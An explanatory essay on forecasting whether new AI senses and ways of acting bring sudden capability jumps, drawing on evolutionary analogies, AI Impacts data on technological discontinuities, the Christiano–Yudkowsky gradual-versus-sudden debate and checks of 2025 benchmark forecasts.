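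The creative tools have arrived. By December 2025, Li's company, World Labs, had launched Marble, which generates worlds that users can explore, according to *What Comes After ChatGPT?* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). Li, Johnson and colleagues also say that current world models lack physics. In July 2026, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) still listed a true understanding of the physical world among AI's biggest unsolved problems. The larger forecast is therefore still open, and Li has a commercial interest in it because World Labs sells world models.

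### Where animals and AI differ

Biologists measure expansion by counting species, and each new species can split again, so even a modest advantage in rate can grow into a large lead. Test scores don't compound like this unless better AI speeds up the development of the next AI. AI Impacts notes that such feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough to dominate. A lasting change of pace is therefore less likely than the comparison suggests. Apparent jumps are more likely, because a score can rise sharply between 0% and 100% while the underlying ability improves steadily.

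In the comparison with evolution, species may correspond better to applications than to scores. If warehouses will buy a robot only if it succeeds 95% of the time, an improvement from 94% to 96% could take sales from zero to thousands, and each buyer might find new uses for the robot. Pratt's forecast was partly about robots spreading into new uses, and the comparison fits that spread better than it fits gains in ability.

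Advances also spread differently in AI than in evolution. An animal lineage with good eyes can't pass them to its competitors, which have to evolve their own. AI companies copy each other within months. DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Copying makes it harder for one company to get far ahead, and a company that leaps forward is often only catching up. But copying also makes an industry-wide change of pace more likely, because a good method soon reaches everyone. Developers can also combine parts from different sources, which animals from different phyla can't do.

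Evolution has no foresight. In Lenski's flasks, bacteria with a weak ability to eat citrate would have lost out early on to bacteria that used glucose better. But a developer can keep working on a nearly useless ability for years because it expects the ability to become useful later. This shortens the delays common in evolution. It also tends to make frontier progress more gradual, because developers test the bad versions and publish their scores before a good version exists.

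Foresight can produce a jump when it leads people to spend a lot of money at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests this as one possible reason nuclear weapons were so far ahead of earlier explosives. By the time people understood that such weapons were possible, it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Secrecy can also make a developer's gradual progress look sudden to everyone else.

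For sight, the most important difference between language models and the first animals with eyes is probably that the models learn a lot about the visible world from people's writing before they receive a picture. Large spillover from sight is therefore less likely than it was for animals, but a fast access gain is more likely.

Li replies that text alone can't capture some kinds of thinking. One of her examples is Eratosthenes, who measured the Earth using shadows. When the sun was directly above one city, it was 7 degrees from vertical in another. That is about one fifty-first of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about 51 times the distance between the cities. This argument is easy to put into words, so the example is weaker than Li suggests. A better one is Watson and Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA, a shape nobody had yet described, by moving metal plates and wire around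 until the pieces fitted. A new modality should add most where people have written least, so touch is more promising than sight.

### One missing part

The best argument for a jump, which doesn't depend on biology, is that a system may be good at everything a task requires except one thing. When it gains what it lacks, strengths that were useless for that task suddenly become valuable.

If a task requires five abilities that work or fail independently, a model's chance of success is the product of the five probabilities. The table compares two invented models. Four of the five abilities each work 95% of the time in the strong model and 60% of the time in the weak one.

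| How often the fifth ability works | Strong model's success | Weak model's success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 24% | 4% |
| 50% | 41% | 6% |
| 70% | 57% | 9% |
| 95% | 77% | 12% |

If the fifth ability goes straight from 10% to 95%, the strong model gains 69 percentage points and the weak one 11. The same new modality could therefore do little for one generation of models and a great deal for a later one. But early versions of a new part are usually poor. If developers first release versions that work 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the strong model improves in four steps of 16 to 20 points each.

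Aircraft are a real example. The first powered plane flew in 1903 and had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Grace estimates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes kept getting faster, but they didn't affect the ocean-crossing record until 1919, when one had the range to fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. It crossed at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

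AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts that jump in how fast a military load could cross the Atlantic at 351 years of earlier progress. But its separate series of airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contains only one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956. Plane speeds rose fairly gradually, and the 351-year jump appeared in a measure that excluded planes until they had the range to cross the ocean.

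For a new AI modality to have a similar effect, four conditions need to hold:

1. The system's other abilities are already strong.
2. Nothing else can do the missing part's job. AI Impacts points out that human drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not bring a jump in navigation. But a computer can't lend a human driver its speed.
3. A poor version of the part is worth almost nothing. A plane that runs out of fuel 100 miles from land sets no record.
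4. No other essential part is missing.

AI modalities usually don't meet the third condition. A model that clicks in the wrong place half the time can still complete short tasks, and a person can step in when it gets stuck. They often don't meet the second condition either, because models can use captions instead of pictures and typed commands instead of a mouse. OpenAI's o3 may be the closest match in AI. Its score on computer tasks more than doubled when a small model found the right place to click for it.

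Even a real jump in ability may not bring a jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since they were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in their cost-effectiveness as explosives.

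One advantage of the missing-part argument is that it can produce testable forecasts. Grace thinks someone who watched rocket speeds rise faster than plane speeds could have predicted the jump in speed that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. A missile must fly very fast to cross an ocean, so the first one that could do so was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. An AI forecaster would similarly have to name the missing part, measure the other parts and estimate when the missing one will be good enough.

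### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts at first judged that jumps of more than ten years of progress were rare in technology, based on about five verified cases. Its larger investigation, last substantially updated in 2020, found at least one such jump in 20 of the 38 trends it covered. AI Impacts judged that ten events had clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

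Even this probably overstates how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts mostly chose cases that looked likely to have done so. On average, a trend had a clear jump of at least a century's progress about once every thousand years. The rate may be higher in modern times, since most of the jumps came after 1800. *A prior for technological discontinuities* suggests that about 4 out of 50 technologies had a large and clear jump, and says that even this may be too high.

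About half of the ten events were new ways of doing an old job, including two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile and the nuclear bomb. This is better evidence for sudden jumps than the fossils are. But several of the other events were unusually large versions of familiar things, such as a pyramid, a ship and a bridge. Some famous inventions also caused no jump that AI Impacts could find. Penicillin, for example, did not put the fall in syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend.

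AI Impacts found that jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of performance closer to the product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a machine could clean in a day. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six performance trends averaged 0.3 and had no jumps of a century or more. If AI follows the same pattern, a new modality is much more likely to cause a jump on a narrow benchmark, such as reading charts, than on a broad index of capability.

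Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A new family of materials made that record jump in the late 1980s, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in rate as a quick observation that needs checking. Reasoning models do fit the pattern, since they started above the old trend and then improved faster.

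AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. AlexNet is perhaps AI's closest equivalent to a first eye, and it was only a few years ahead of trend. But that trend was based on just two years of earlier results, so this is weak evidence. Ten years is also a long time in AI, and a jump of one year would matter to most forecasters.

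### Humans, chimpanzees and language

People who disagree about whether AI will advance suddenly or gradually usually argue about a different part of evolution, the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 that this gap hints at a threshold for general intelligence. Our DNA is very similar to a chimpanzee's, but only humans build rockets, so he reasoned that a mind might become far more powerful once the last component is in place. In 2022 his colleague Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new subjects. He compared this to human brains, which evolved to help people survive and reproduce but turned out to be capable of physics.

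Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their example doesn't support the argument about new senses and limbs. Chimpanzees have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, so it wasn't a new organ for sensing or acting that separated us from them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in 2018. He argued that when many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody can usually build a slightly worse version slightly earlier. He thought exceptions were likely when few people are trying or when a partial success is useless, as with a nuclear chain reaction. The gradual change he predicted would still be very fast. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

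Christiano responds to the chimpanzee argument by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that evolution had largely neglected. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they are less likely to have missed such an easy gain. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success more to sharing ideas in groups, through innovations such as language, than to individual intelligence.

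The AI researcher Quintin Pope developed a similar point in 2023. People learn quickly during their lives, but before there was much culture, most of what a person had learned died with them. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful things and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. In the long run, the amount that each generation inherits settles at:

inherited knowledge = 100 × r ÷ (1 − r)

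If each generation learns 100 new things on its own and passes on 10% of everything it knows, the inheritance eventually levels off at about 11 things. At 50% it levels off at 100, at 90% at 900, and at 99% at 9,900. Better teaching can therefore expand knowledge enormously even if nobody gets better at learning.

Pope argues that our ancestors escaped from an extreme inefficiency that AI does not have, because developers already train models on much of what humanity has written down and keep their data and methods from one model to the next. Pope does allow for fast progress from other causes, such as AI that does AI research or gathers new data for itself. Gathering data could require new senses and ways of acting, so they could still matter a great deal.

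One objection to Pope is that symbolic language may have been a sudden innovation. A shared set of symbols is more like a code than a quantity of data, and a group that has one can coordinate a hunt and pass on knowledge that its members could not convey before. Language would then be the closest thing in human evolution to a new modality that caused rapid expansion. But nobody knows how suddenly language arose, and the formula shows that a gradual improvement in passing on knowledge could also have had dramatic effects.

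Language models began with language, so AI has already made this particular leap. The nearest future equivalent might be models exchanging information in a format of their own. Eric Drexler, a researcher who studies advanced technologies, has argued that this would be more efficient than human language. It would be a new modality, and its effect on capability is an open question.

The measurements so far support Christiano and Pope. The biggest well-documented jump in AI's general capability came from reasoning models and equalled about nine months of earlier progress on the ECI. That is large for a single step but small compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans. This evidence can't rule out a larger jump once AI does most AI research.

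### Forecasts with a number and a date

Unlike Pratt and Li, some forecasters have named a measure and a deadline. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people on what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
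|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer control) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On RE-Bench, the starting program scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. OpenAI announced much better results on software and mathematics soon after the survey opened, so some participants had seen them.

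OSWorld is the only one of the five benchmarks that tests mouse and keyboard control. Its record score rose faster than the median forecast, but the error of about 13 points was smaller than the 20-point error on Cybench. Forecasters therefore did not find progress with the newer way of acting unusually hard to predict. Those who predicted low scores tended to think that OSWorld required skill with images, which language models struggled with. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this obstacle, because models can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface.

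By June 2025, the median forecast from 11 people on the prediction site Metaculus was 72.3%, which was almost exactly right (Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, 2024). They had half a year's extra results to work from, and some of their accuracy was luck, because the benchmark's developers changed many of the tasks in July.

The survey's participants forecast benchmark scores fairly accurately but were much worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error, but demand for AI still grew much faster than most of them expected. A new modality could similarly cause a burst of commercial use without a jump in general capability.

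Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, also predicted that the record on the ECI would reach 169 by the end of December 2026. The record was 154 when she made the prediction and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast was close to the trend. By 11 November the record was already 174. The extra 5 points equal roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate. Extending the trend, without any assumption about new senses or limbs, therefore came within months of the right answer.

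### Questions to ask about a new modality

When a company announces that its AI has gained a new sense or way of acting, seven questions help to show how much has changed:

1. Is the ability new to AI, or only to this company? GPT-5.4's leap in computer control, for example, mostly brought OpenAI level with its competitors.
2. How well could models already do the job another way? If a caption or a typed command works nearly as well, the new modality adds little.
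3. Which existing score should rise, and what did its trend predict for this date? An access gain alone doesn't count.
4. What else changed? Testers should run the same model with the modality switched on and off, and allow the same number of steps and attempts each time.
5. Does the model improve at tasks that don't need the modality? The best test is to train a second model in the same way but without it.
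6. What is still missing? A robot with excellent hands will not do much housework if it forgets what it was asked to do.
7. Do the next few models keep improving faster than before?
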